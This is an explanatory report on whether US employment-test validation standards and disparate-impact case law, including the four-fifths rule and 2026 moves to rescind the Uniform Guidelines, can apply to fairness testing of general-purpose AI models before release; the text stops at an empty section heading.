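# Adapting Employment Test Validation Standards to Fairness Testing of General-Purpose AI Models Before Release

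## Hiring tests, validation and the problem of a model with no stated use

Validating an employment test means gathering evidence that the test supports the hiring decisions an employer makes with it. The methods come from industrial psychology and gained legal weight in the United States after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII of the act forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Many employers at the time gave applicants written tests, which often screened out Black applicants at higher rates, whether or not anyone intended it. The disputes that followed led to a two-step routine. The first step is to compare how often the employer selects applicants from each group. If the rates differ a lot, the second step is to ask whether the test measures something the job requires.

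General-purpose AI models now do some of the work that written tests used to do. The company that releases such a model does not know which customers will use it for hiring, or for which jobs. It is not yet clear whether the company can learn anything about the model's fairness before release from the standard methods for validating employment tests.

### One employer, one test

An insurance company hiring claims clerks might give all of its several hundred applicants a written test and interview those who pass.

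The test is a *selection procedure*, meaning any test, score, interview or rule that an employer uses to decide whether to hire, promote or advance someone. The term comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), federal standards issued jointly by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other agencies. The definition is broad enough to include casual interviews and unscored application forms, so the insurer's interview is a selection procedure too.

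A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who get through. Suppose that 90% of the white applicants pass the test and 67% of the Black applicants do, the figures in a worked example by Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. Dividing a group's rate by the rate of the group with the highest one gives the *impact ratio*:

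0.67 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.74

A substantially lower selection rate for one group is *adverse impact*. As a rule of thumb for "substantially", the agencies adopted the *four-fifths rule*: they generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The insurer's test falls short. With 90% of white applicants passing, at least 72% of Black applicants would have to pass for the ratio to reach 0.8, which is five more in every hundred. (The rule has statistical faults, and courts do not treat it as the legal test.)

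Adverse impact is a statistical finding. It does not prove that the insurer broke the law or that the test is a bad one. Under the Uniform Guidelines, however, an employer must justify a selection procedure that has adverse impact, but need not validate one that has none. The agencies also look at the whole selection process before its parts. If the interview evened out the difference, so that the insurer hired both groups at similar rates, the agencies would usually not challenge the written test.

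### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Lawyers distinguish two theories of discrimination under Title VII. Disparate treatment is deliberate discrimination, such as setting a separate pass mark for women. Under disparate impact, a neutral practice with adverse impact is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. Raghavan and Kim outline three steps in a disparate impact case, with the burden of proof shifting from one party to the other between steps.

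1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. An applicant who failed the insurer's test would usually do this with statistics on who passed. Pointing to the make-up of the workforce is not enough, because the plaintiff has to connect the disparity to the test.
2. The employer shows that the practice is, in the words of Title VII, "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Validation studies enter the case here.
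3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a *less discriminatory alternative*, another practice that would serve the employer's purpose with less adverse impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. Against the insurer, this might be a shorter test that picks equally accurate clerks with an impact ratio of 0.9.

The phrase "for the position in question" means that the insurer has to show that its test suits the hiring of claims clerks, not that it is a good test in general. The insurer cannot begin that defence until somebody names a position.

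The federal government is withdrawing the Guidelines. The Justice Department declared them unconstitutional in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), and the EEOC then sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its hiring rules in July 2026 but kept its own requirement of a sound job analysis. Title VII remains in force, with all three steps in its text.

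### Evidence that a test is valid

A *job analysis* is a systematic study of what a job consists of and requires. The insurer would have someone watch and interview claims clerks and write down what they do: read customers' letters, enter figures on a form, check a claim against the policy, and telephone people whose papers are incomplete. The analysis would also record which of these tasks matter most. The insurer can then gather any of the three kinds of evidence that the agencies accept.

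*Criterion-related evidence* is data showing that test scores predict or correlate with job performance. The insurer might compare clerks' test scores with the number of errors in the claims they process during their first year. The Uniform Guidelines set a conventional statistical threshold: the relationship should be one that would arise by chance no more than one time in twenty. They also warn that supervisors who know the test scores may let them influence their ratings of the clerks. The correlation would then mostly reflect that influence rather than the clerks' performance.

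*Content evidence* is data showing that the test's content represents important parts of the job. If clerks spend most of the day turning letters into claim forms, the insurer could give applicants a letter and a blank form to fill in. The evidence gets stronger as the exercise gets closer to the actual work. The agencies did not allow employers to rely on content evidence for tests of broad traits, including intelligence, personality, judgment and leadership. A puzzle about rotating shapes, for example, is not a sample of claims work.

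For traits like these an employer needs *construct evidence*, meaning data showing that the test measures a trait and that the trait matters for the job. The insurer might show that its test measures carefulness and that careful clerks make fewer mistaken payments. The agencies warned employers that gathering this evidence would be "extensive and arduous".

All three start from the job analysis because each compares something with the job. An employer needs to know which parts of the work count before it can choose a sensible performance measure. It needs to know what an exercise is supposed to represent before it can call the exercise representative, and which tasks suffer from carelessness before it can say that carefulness matters. The agencies allowed one narrow exception. An employer can use a few plain outcomes, such as error rate, absenteeism or length of service, without a full job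 analysis if it can show that the outcome is important in its own setting. Showing this still requires some knowledge of the particular workplace.

### What a validation study needs

A criterion-related study, which an employer relying on construct evidence will normally need as well, needs four things.

It needs a job, for the reasons just given.

A validation study needs an applicant pool. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the people in the study should resemble, as far as feasible, the candidates normally available in the relevant labor market, including its mix of races, sexes and ethnic groups. There must also be enough of them, with enough variation in their test scores and job performance, for the study to detect a real relationship between the two.

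The study needs a cutoff, or some other rule that turns scores into decisions, because a test's impact ratio depends on the pass mark and the applicants. The insurer's pass mark lets through 90% of white applicants and 67% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.74. If the test and applicants stay the same, and each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, raising the mark until half the white applicants pass would let through only about 20% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.4. Lowering it until 98% of white applicants pass would let through about 89% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91, which is well above the four-fifths line. The validity evidence needed also depends on how the scores are used. Evidence that justifies a simple pass mark may be too weak to justify ranking applicants from best to worst, since ranking assumes that a few extra points mean a better clerk.

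Last, the study needs an outcome for the test to predict, such as errors, output or a supervisor's rating. Content evidence doesn't require a measured outcome, but it depends even more on what the job involves.

These requirements make the result specific to a particular use. The agencies spoke of validating a procedure for each purpose an employer uses it for, and they were cautious about judging fairness in the abstract. Fairness in their technical sense concerns whether a group's lower scores correspond to lower job performance. They wrote that it depends on the validity evidence and on how the employer will use the procedure, and that it "cannot necessarily be specified in advance" without examining both.

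### A model at release

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that people can use for many tasks, most of them not specified when it is released. Familiar examples are the large language models behind today's chatbots. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines providers and deployers in terms close to those of the European Union's AI Act. A *provider* makes a general-purpose model available to others, as Meta does when it publishes the weights of its Llama models, and as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they sell access over the internet. A *deployer* puts the model to a particular use, either internally or in a product for customers. An insurer that screens résumés with a model is a deployer, and so is a software vendor that builds a screening product on another company's model and sells it to insurers. Under the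 AI Act, a deployer that modifies a model heavily enough may also take on a provider's obligations.

Now let the insurer adopt such a model, and let it find three uses for it.

The insurer first has the model rank résumés and invites the top fifty applicants to interview, so the model does what the written test did. The insurer can count who reaches the top fifty, calculate an impact ratio for each group, and a year later compare the clerks' ranks with their error rates. All four requirements are met, but the insurer supplied them: the opening for clerks, the applicants, the cutoff of fifty, and the error records. It also wrote the instructions that tell the model what to look for. A hospital that ranks nurses' résumés with the same model will supply its own versions of all four and write different instructions.

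Next, the insurer has the model summarise recordings of interviews, so that a manager can decide whom to hire without listening to them all. The summary still feeds a hiring decision, so it plausibly counts as part of a selection procedure under the agencies' broad definition, but it has no cutoff and no score to correlate with error rates. The harm to look for might instead be that the summaries leave out more of what applicants with strong accents said, and the manager then marks those applicants down. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose unscored procedure has adverse impact should remove the impact, turn the procedure into a scored one and validate that, or find some other lawful justification. If the insurer took the second option, it would be validating a rating form filled in using the model's summary, rather than the summary itself.

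Finally, the insurer has the model draft rejection letters. The insurer has already made its decisions, so the letters can't change that round's selection rates, and the impact ratio would be the same even if the model wrote warmly to one group and curtly to another. But if the letters invite one group to apply again and not another, the next pool of applicants may look different, and the agencies did treat discouraging applicants by race or sex as relevant to adverse impact. However, a validation study of the letters would have no score to examine and no performance to predict.

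When the provider released the model, it did not have claims clerks in mind, and it had no applicants, top fifty or error records to examine. The provider could not have known whether anyone would use the model to rank people or only to write to them. Raman and colleagues describe this as a seeming paradox, since researchers broadly agree that fairness depends on context and a general-purpose model by definition serves many contexts. They therefore decline to prescribe outcomes for these models, such as a selection-rate ratio of at least 80%.

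The difficulty is only partly new. Test publishers have long sold tests to employers they had never met. The agencies anticipated this and let employers rely on publishers' studies under certain conditions, while holding the employers responsible for the result. But the publisher of a clerical test knows that its customers will use it to score people and has a fair idea of the jobs, whereas the provider of a general-purpose model may not know either of these things.

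Testing before use also has advantages. Raghavan and Kim point out that a court examines a practice's past effects on real applicants, using whatever records survive. They note that a developer or auditor who examines a tool during development has information that is unavailable later, and can check for kinds of discrimination that comparing selection rates would miss. They are mainly discussing tools built for hiring, whose purpose is known from the start.

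A provider whose model has no stated use could try to invent one. It could write a job description for a claims clerk, generate a thousand résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, have the model pick the best hundred, and compute an impact ratio. The ratio would measure the model's actual behavior, but the job, the applicants and the cutoff would be guesses about what deployers will do. The provider also would have no job performance to compare with the model's choices, because the applicants are invented.

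## What courts and regulators have accepted as proof of validity

Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", so judges have decided what counts as proof in rulings on particular selection procedures, such as a power company's aptitude tests, a police entrance exam and a timed run for transit officers. None of the rulings below concerned an AI model, but each records what evidence an employer offered and whether the judges accepted it. Most of that evidence has some counterpart for a model that screens or ranks applicants.

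### General ability tests

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employer had no validation study. Duke Power had long kept Black employees at its North Carolina generating plant in the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the all-white departments. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company added two commercial tests to its diploma requirement for jobs outside the labor department. One was the Wonderlic, a short general intelligence test, and the other measured mechanical comprehension. The Court cited EEOC figures showing that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included these two, an impact ratio of about 0.1.

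The company's evidence was an executive's testimony that the requirements would generally improve the quality of the workforce, but employees who had never met them were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. Title VII expressly permits "professionally developed" ability tests, and the company argued that this covered tests bought from a reputable publisher. The Court wrote that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract", and unanimously read the provision as protecting only job-related tests.

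Providers usually cite a model's scores on broad tests of reasoning and knowledge as evidence of its quality. Under *Griggs*, the question is whether the model's ratings of applicants relate to the job, which those scores don't measure. A model could do very well on law and medical exams and still rank claims clerks by how polished their prose is. An employer that relied on the model's general reputation would be in roughly the same position as Duke Power, which used the Wonderlic test without showing that it was related to job performance.

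In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina paper mill even though the mill had produced a validation study. The mill used two general ability tests to decide who could enter its skilled lines of work. Shortly before trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study that plant officials then ran without him. They compared current employees' test scores with supervisors' judgments of their work in ten groups of jobs. The Court judged the study against the EEOC's guidelines of the time, which required scores to be "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior".

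The Court found four faults.

- The results were patchy. One test correlated significantly with performance in only three of eight lines of work. The other came in two supposedly interchangeable forms, and in four groups of jobs one form gave a significant result while the other did not.
- The supervisors had no clear standard. The mill told them to say which of two employees did the better job, and nobody could tell what they had in mind when they answered.
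- The study looked at people near the top of each line, but the mill used the tests on people entering at the bottom.
- The people in the study were experienced white workers. The applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white.

*Albemarle* also contains the rule on borrowing results. An employer may use a test for a job that nobody has studied only if there are "no significant differences" between that job and the ones in the study. The mill had not analyzed the skills that any of its jobs needed, so it had no way to show this, and the uneven results suggested that the jobs did differ. (Psychologists have since pooled many studies to argue that validity travels further than the Court assumed.)

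On this reasoning, a provider could not offer good results for claims clerks as evidence for warehouse supervisors unless someone had first analyzed both jobs. The provider could make that easier by publishing exactly which job, instructions and applicants it tested, so that a deployer could compare them with its own. The problem with the two test forms may be even more relevant, because if two versions of a short paper test could give different results, it would be risky to assume that evidence about one version of a model holds for the next version, or for the same model with reworded instructions.

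### Training grades and job content

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted a study linking scores on a police hiring test to performance in the police training school, although the department had no data showing that high scorers made better officers. Applicants to the Washington, D.C., police had to pass the written test of verbal ability, which the federal civil service also used. Over about three years, 57% of Black applicants and 13% of white applicants failed it, which gives an impact ratio of 0.49. The Court reasoned that recruits needed some minimum verbal skill to get through the training course. Lawyers mostly cite the case for its constitutional holding that a neutral practice does not deny equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another.

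Two dissenting justices objected that the study compared one written test with another. People who do well on verbal tests tend to do well on written exams in a training course, whether or not either has much to do with policing. Their objection still seems right as a matter of measurement. The ruling is also weaker precedent than it looks, because the Court was applying civil service law to the test rather than Title VII.

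*Davis* offers some help to deployers but less to providers. An employer that cannot wait a year for error rates might compare a model's rankings with new clerks' grades in their training course. But the Court accepted success in the specific course that the applicants were about to enter, and a provider has no such course. The dissenters' objection would also apply to any attempt to validate a language model's ratings against other written material, because high marks on both might simply reflect fluent writing.

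Police departments have more often relied on content evidence. The leading appellate treatment is *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission*, which the federal appeals court for New York decided in 1980. Tens of thousands of people had taken an entrance exam for the New York City police. The court set out five requirements for an exam of this kind:

1. The test-makers must have carried out a suitable job analysis.
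2. They must have used reasonable competence in constructing the test.
3. The content of the test must relate to the content of the job.
4. The content of the test must also be representative of the job.
5. The scoring system must usefully select the applicants who can do the job better.

The exam tested whether applicants could remember details, fill in forms and apply a general rule to a particular situation. The court allowed content evidence for an ability that was no more abstract than necessary. It did not treat these abilities as abstract traits requiring construct evidence, so it was prepared to accept the exam's content. The city lost on the fifth requirement. It hired in order of score, and a great many candidates near the top scored within a point or two of one another, but the city had not shown that such small differences meant anything. It had also not justified its pass mark.

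Before release, a provider could meet only the second of the five requirements, and only in part. It can build and test a rating system competently, but the other four requirements depend on a particular job. The scoring requirement is a serious one for language models, which readily give one applicant 87 and another 86. An insurer that interviews the top fifty applicants would need some evidence that the fiftieth is better than the fifty-first, or at least that scores near the cutoff are stable when it runs the model again.

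Employers can win these cases with modest evidence. In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), Black and Hispanic police officers in Massachusetts challenged the exam that Boston and other cities used to promote sergeants. The exam combined a multiple-choice test, which counted for most of the score, with a rating of education and experience, and it was based largely on a job analysis from 1991. The officers argued that it barely tested what a sergeant does, such as leading a squad or dealing with the public. The cities' own expert called the combination only minimally valid. Two of the three appeals judges still upheld the exam, accepting the trial judge's finding that it covered enough of the job. They also held that the officers had not proved that an alternative, such as adding oral and role-playing exercises, would have led to more minority promotions. The third judge thought the exam tested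 too little of the job to be valid.

*Lopez* suggests that a deployer would need a job analysis and an expert who could explain, under questioning, how the model's ratings relate to that analysis. The model would not have to assess every part of the job, and the study would not have to be perfect. The Massachusetts expert could read every question on the exam, but an expert on a language model would have only its instructions and a sample of its ratings as evidence of what the ratings represent.

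### One stage of a longer process

The agencies usually did not challenge a test if the employer's final selection rates were similar across groups. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) shows that applicants still can. A Connecticut state agency used a written exam as the first stage in choosing supervisors. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. In the later stages the agency favored Black candidates who had passed, and it ultimately promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. The majority wrote that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, and that treating other members of a group well later does not remedy the harm to someone who fails an unjustified test.

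Under *Teal*, a provider or software vendor cannot defend a model by saying that a person makes the final decision. If a model decides which résumés a manager sees, the model's own selection rates matter, however carefully the manager chooses among the remaining candidates. The ruling also gives some legal reason to test a model separately from the process around it. But the component the Court examined was a specific exam with a set pass mark, given to a known group of 329 candidates. A model without instructions or a cutoff is not yet a component in this sense.

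In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), all eight justices who took part agreed that disparate impact analysis can apply to subjective decisions as well as scored tests. Employers could no longer hope to avoid it by dropping tests and relying on managers' judgment. Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, had applied for four promotions and lost each one to a white candidate chosen by supervisors without formal criteria. The justices split over what evidence an employer needs to defend its practices. Justice O'Connor, writing for four of them, said that even an employer defending a standardized test does not have to produce a formal validation study. Three others thought this made the defense too easy and pointed out that psychologists have ways to study subjective assessments too.

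After *Watson*, a deployer cannot exempt a model from disparate impact law by having it write comments instead of scores. An applicant can still challenge the insurer's use of a model to summarize interviews for a manager. However, the applicant would have to connect the disparity to the summaries, and their effect may be hard to separate from that of the recording and the manager's own impressions.

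Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a plaintiff must normally identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, but may challenge the whole process if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". A product that merges résumés, interviews and test results into one recommendation could well fit this exception. If the provider or deployer kept records of what the model contributed at each stage, both sides could more easily identify what needs justifying.

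### How strong the evidence has to be

The exception was a small part of the 1991 Act, which Congress passed mainly to undo parts of *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). The case came from Alaskan salmon canneries where, according to the Office of Legal Counsel, most cannery workers were nonwhite and most workers in better jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that this contrast proved nothing by itself, and that the plaintiffs had to show which hiring practice had caused it. The Court also made it easier for employers to defend a practice. The practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way", but it did not have to be essential. The employer only had to produce some evidence that it served those goals, and the plaintiffs then had to persuade the court that it did not.

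The Act put the burden of persuasion back on the employer. It kept the requirement to identify a practice, with the exception just described. Legislators could not agree on a definition of how much necessity an employer must prove, so they wrote instead that they meant to codify the concepts of business necessity and job-relatedness from *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Those decisions had used several different phrases, so courts still had to choose among them.

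The federal appeals court in Philadelphia adopted a demanding standard in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999). An employer has to show that its cutoff measures the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. SEPTA, the region's transit authority, required applicants for its police force to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. About 12% of women passed, compared with nearly 60% of men, a ratio of roughly 0.2. SEPTA defended the test with an expert and several studies, and the trial judge accepted that fitter officers perform better. The appeals court held that this was not enough, because "more is better" can justify almost any cutoff.

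The case went back to the trial judge, and SEPTA won in 2002. One study had compared people's run times with their performance on a set of job standards. Those who passed the run met the standards 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 5% to 20% for those who failed. Two of the three appeals judges thought this was enough because it showed that most people who failed the run could not do the work.

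Few deployers of a model could produce figures like these. The insurer shortlists fifty applicants because that is how many it has time to interview, and the fifty-first may be able to process claims too. To satisfy *Lanning*, the insurer would have to find the score below which people generally fail at the job, then explain why it rejected applicants who scored above it. Not all courts elsewhere have gone so far, and *Lopez* shows how different the result can be. A provider preparing evidence for customers across the United States therefore has no single standard of proof to meet, even under federal law alone.

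### Changing a test before anyone takes it

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), what an employer could do after learning that a test had adverse impact depended heavily on timing. New Haven, Connecticut, paid a specialist firm to write promotion exams for its fire department. To analyze the jobs, the firm interviewed officers, surveyed them and rode along with them. Among candidates for lieutenant, 58% of white, 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic firefighters passed. Based on the results, the city could not have promoted any Black candidates to the posts then vacant. It threw the results out because it feared a disparate impact suit, and a group of firefighters who had done well then sued.

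The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which Title VII would excuse only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. The difference in pass rates was large enough for a plaintiff to make an initial case of disparate impact, but it was far from a strong basis on its own. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. The majority thought the job analysis was evidence that the exams were job related, and noted that the city had never asked the firm for the technical report the firm was ready to supply.

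The majority added that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design the test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. This is the most encouraging passage in the case law for testing before release. A provider that finds its model marking down résumés with certain names, and fixes the fault before anyone uses the model, has taken nothing away from an applicant. A deployer that looks at its first shortlist, dislikes the racial mix and switches to another model is much closer to New Haven. The ruling leaves a good deal open in between, including how far a designer may go in adjusting a model to close a gap. (The 1991 Act separately forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex.)

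### The Justice Department's 2026 reading

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that it had been demanding too much proof from employers. The office reasons that the Constitution bars the government from pushing employers into race-based decisions, and that employers will hire by quota to protect themselves if almost any test has adverse impact on somebody and the defense is hard to prove. It concludes that officials should read Title VII to avoid this problem, and use disparate impact to detect practices likely to conceal deliberate discrimination.

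In the office's view, three rules follow. First, the employer need only show that a practice "rationally serves" a valid business purpose. Second, the plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. Third, the plaintiff must identify an alternative that has less impact and works equally well, including on cost. Under the opinion, aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements are presumed to be job related, and only an arbitrary practice with no plausible connection to the job could be unlawful. The Justice Department announced that employers could use such practices "without fear of violating Title VII" on the basis of different group outcomes alone.

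The opinion also attacks the Uniform Guidelines for their paperwork. It counts the items that the Guidelines call "essential" in documenting a study: 34 for criterion-related evidence, 19 for content evidence and 25 for construct evidence. These include a full description of each performance measure and how the employer collected it, and the average and spread of the test scores. The counts are a fair indication of the burden on a small employer but a weaker guide to the standard of proof, since the items concern how to write up a study, and an employer can omit one if it gives a sufficient reason. A reader would also need many of the items to judge the study. A provider could fill in some of them before release, though not the ones about job performance.

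*Griggs* is the hardest precedent for the opinion. The opinion now presumes that aptitude tests and high school diploma requirements are job related, but the Supreme Court struck down Duke Power's use of both in that case. Duke Power had a plausible business purpose, and the trial court had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that the facts still carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the segregated jobs and when the company introduced the tests. The facts do show that risk, but the Court said explicitly that good intent does not save a test that works as a barrier and has no relation to the job. The office acknowledges the passage and proposes to "update" the framework in light of later cases.

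A group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on July 1. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of both documents, sets out their main arguments. The first is that Title VII's text addresses effects. Since 1964 it has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of employment opportunities. (The Supreme Court relied on this clause in *Griggs* and *Teal*.) The group also objects to the presumption of job-relatedness, because the statute makes the employer prove job-relatedness. The 1991 Act supports this objection, since it requires the employer to "demonstrate" that the practice is job related and defines that word to include the burden of persuasion.

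On the constitutional question, the former officials rely on a long line of Supreme Court decisions, especially the majority opinion in *Ricci*. Those decisions enforced Title VII's bans on both intentional discrimination and disparate impact without finding a conflict with equal protection, and the *Ricci* majority reconciled the two bans through its strong-basis test. The office relies instead on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court limited liability under the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The former officials answer that a case about drawing congressional districts by race has little bearing on hiring tests. Another of the office's main authorities, *Inclusive Communities* (2015), is a housing case in which the Court warned that disparate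 impact claims need limits to avoid encouraging quotas, but upheld such claims.

The opinion has better support on the narrower question of whether employers need formal studies. Justice O'Connor's plurality in *Watson* said they do not, and *Lopez* upheld an exam on evidence that few psychologists would consider strong. Justice Blackmun had already raised the worry about quotas in *Albemarle*, where he agreed with the result but warned against applying the EEOC's guidelines too rigidly. The *Brief for the United States and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* took the other side in that case, arguing that the appeals court was right to judge the mill's study by those guidelines. Taken together, the precedents leave room for less paperwork and for imperfect studies. They give much less support for presuming that a test is job related, because the employers in *Griggs* and *Albemarle*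 lost for lack of proof.

If courts adopted the Justice Department's reading, a deployer might need only a plausible explanation of why an AI model's ratings help it choose clerks, and a provider would have little legal reason to gather validity evidence. The former officials warn of this, and call disparate impact one of the few legal guardrails that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers.

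The Department's reading could also discourage some fairness work. Under the opinion, even a race-neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that asked its vendor to narrow a gap in selection rates might worry that this applies to its request, despite what the *Ricci* majority said about designing tests. Keeping applicants' names from affecting a model's output looks safer, since the aim is to treat otherwise identical applicants the same.

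### What remains in force

Much of the Uniform Guidelines never had the force of law. In its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026), the EEOC notes that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The validation standards are the agencies' interpretation of the statute, though judges have often found that interpretation persuasive. This probably explains why the EEOC is withdrawing the Guidelines in two parts. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to rescind the interpretive part by a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The recordkeeping part, which requires employers to keep selection data by race and sex, must go through public comment first.

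The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) acted sooner, with an interim rule that removed the Guidelines from federal hiring regulations on July 31, 2026. OPM allowed 60 days for comments before deciding whether to revise, withdraw or finalize the rule. The rule does not cover private employers. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* explains that the EEOC's own version of the Guidelines remained valid for them.

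By October, the EEOC's proposal to rescind the Guidelines was under White House review, Law360 reported. The EEOC missed its November target and had not published a final rule by December 5, 2026, so the Guidelines remained in effect. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) advises employers that the existing requirements apply until the agency completes each rulemaking. In June, the White House's regulatory office renewed the paperwork approval for the Guidelines' recordkeeping without changes through June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. That renewal does not prevent the EEOC from repealing the Guidelines.

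In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also voted two to one to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their workforce. According to Seyfarth, Commissioner Kotagal defended the data as necessary for disparate impact analyses and validation studies. An employer that stopped collecting the data would find it hard to calculate an impact ratio for a model or any other selection procedure.

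None of this changes Title VII, which only Congress can amend. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what the EEOC decides to enforce. They can also still quote *Albemarle*, in which the Supreme Court made the EEOC's early standard for validity part of its ruling. The National Law Review points out that it is unclear whether judges will keep consulting the more detailed Guidelines after a rescission. Either way, employers would lose an official method for proving their defense but could still face the claim.

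Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warns employers that plaintiffs will generally sue the company that used an AI tool rather than the one that built it, although a pending case against the software firm Workday is testing how far vendors are liable too. The law firm advises employers to find out whether anyone has independently validated a product before they buy it, and to make sure the contract requires cooperation with audits and investigations.

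## Statistical studies of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is the best-known way to decide whether a gap between groups' selection rates is large enough to need explaining. This decision comes before an employer has to justify its selection process in court. Developers of AI models have also adopted the rule, often as a pass mark for fairness, although officials designed it only for this initial check.

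### A compromise between 70% and 90%

The four-fifths rule comes from California, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces its earliest mention to guidance that the state issued in 1972. The drafters wanted a statistical test as the first step, but they knew that the state's field consultants could not run one, so they settled for a ratio that anyone could calculate by hand. A significance test was necessary only if the ratio fell below 80%. Watkins and Chen found no official reason for choosing 80%, but according to one account of the drafting, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%.

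A federal contracting office used the four-fifths ratio in a 1974 memo as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and four agencies put it in the Uniform Guidelines in 1978. At the time, the EEOC faced as many as 80,000 investigations a year, and its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, spoke publicly about having to choose among them. In their questions and answers on the Guidelines, the agencies describe the rule as a way of "keeping the attention of the enforcement agencies on serious discrepancies" and say it is not a legal definition.

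The rule has several exceptions, which people who quote it tend to leave out. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still be adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if the gap appears because special recruiting has changed who applies.

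The recruiting exception matters because wider recruiting can lower the ratio of pass rates. Suppose 50 Black applicants normally take the insurer's test and 20 pass, a rate of 40%, while white applicants pass at 45%. The ratio is 0.89. The insurer then advertises in new places, and 150 Black applicants take the test and 45 pass. More than twice as many Black applicants now pass, but their pass rate has dropped to 30% and the ratio to 0.67, which is below four-fifths. An official who looked only at the ratio would investigate the insurer, even though the ratio fell because the insurer recruited more widely.

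When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may also consider results from a longer period, or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere, under the Guidelines. Like borrowed validation studies, this evidence helps a provider only after someone has chosen a use for the model.

### The rule in court

Judges never adopted the four-fifths rule as the legal test. Justice O'Connor noted in *Watson* that critics had attacked it on technical grounds and that it had been no "more than a rule of thumb for the courts". In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), a challenge to a firefighter exam, a federal appeals court called it "not legally binding". Another appeals court wrote in *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (2010), an unpublished ruling in a suit against Amtrak, that the rule had "not been particularly persuasive", at least as a requirement plaintiffs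 must meet to get a case started.

*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) shows that the legal test can differ sharply from the four-fifths rule. Boston tested its police officers' hair for drugs. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers' tests and 0.3% of white officers' tests were positive, so the pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99. But chance alone would almost never produce even that small a gap across the thousands of tests the city had run. The appeals court held that the officers had met the first step of a disparate impact case. It wrote that courts should not treat the four-fifths rule as "generally decisive", and it declined to require the gap to be large in practical terms.

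Raghavan and Kim also cite cases in which a ratio below 0.8 did not establish disparate impact, particularly where few people had taken the test. They conclude that such a ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish it. Courts usually look at a significance test first, and some then ask whether the gap is large enough to matter.

Outside employment, the rule has even less standing. Watkins and Chen note that federal fair lending regulations do not mention it in connection with disparate impact, and that the Justice Department warns in its manual on discrimination in federally funded programs that the rule does not suit every kind of disparity. Even the federal office that oversees contractors' hiring, whose predecessor wrote the 1974 memo, has dropped the rule from its compliance manual.

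The EEOC's planned rescission of the Uniform Guidelines would remove the rule's official text, and the Justice Department has sent the White House a matching proposal, according to the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results*. Neither would affect the significance tests, because courts took those from statistics rather than the Guidelines.

### Chance and sample size

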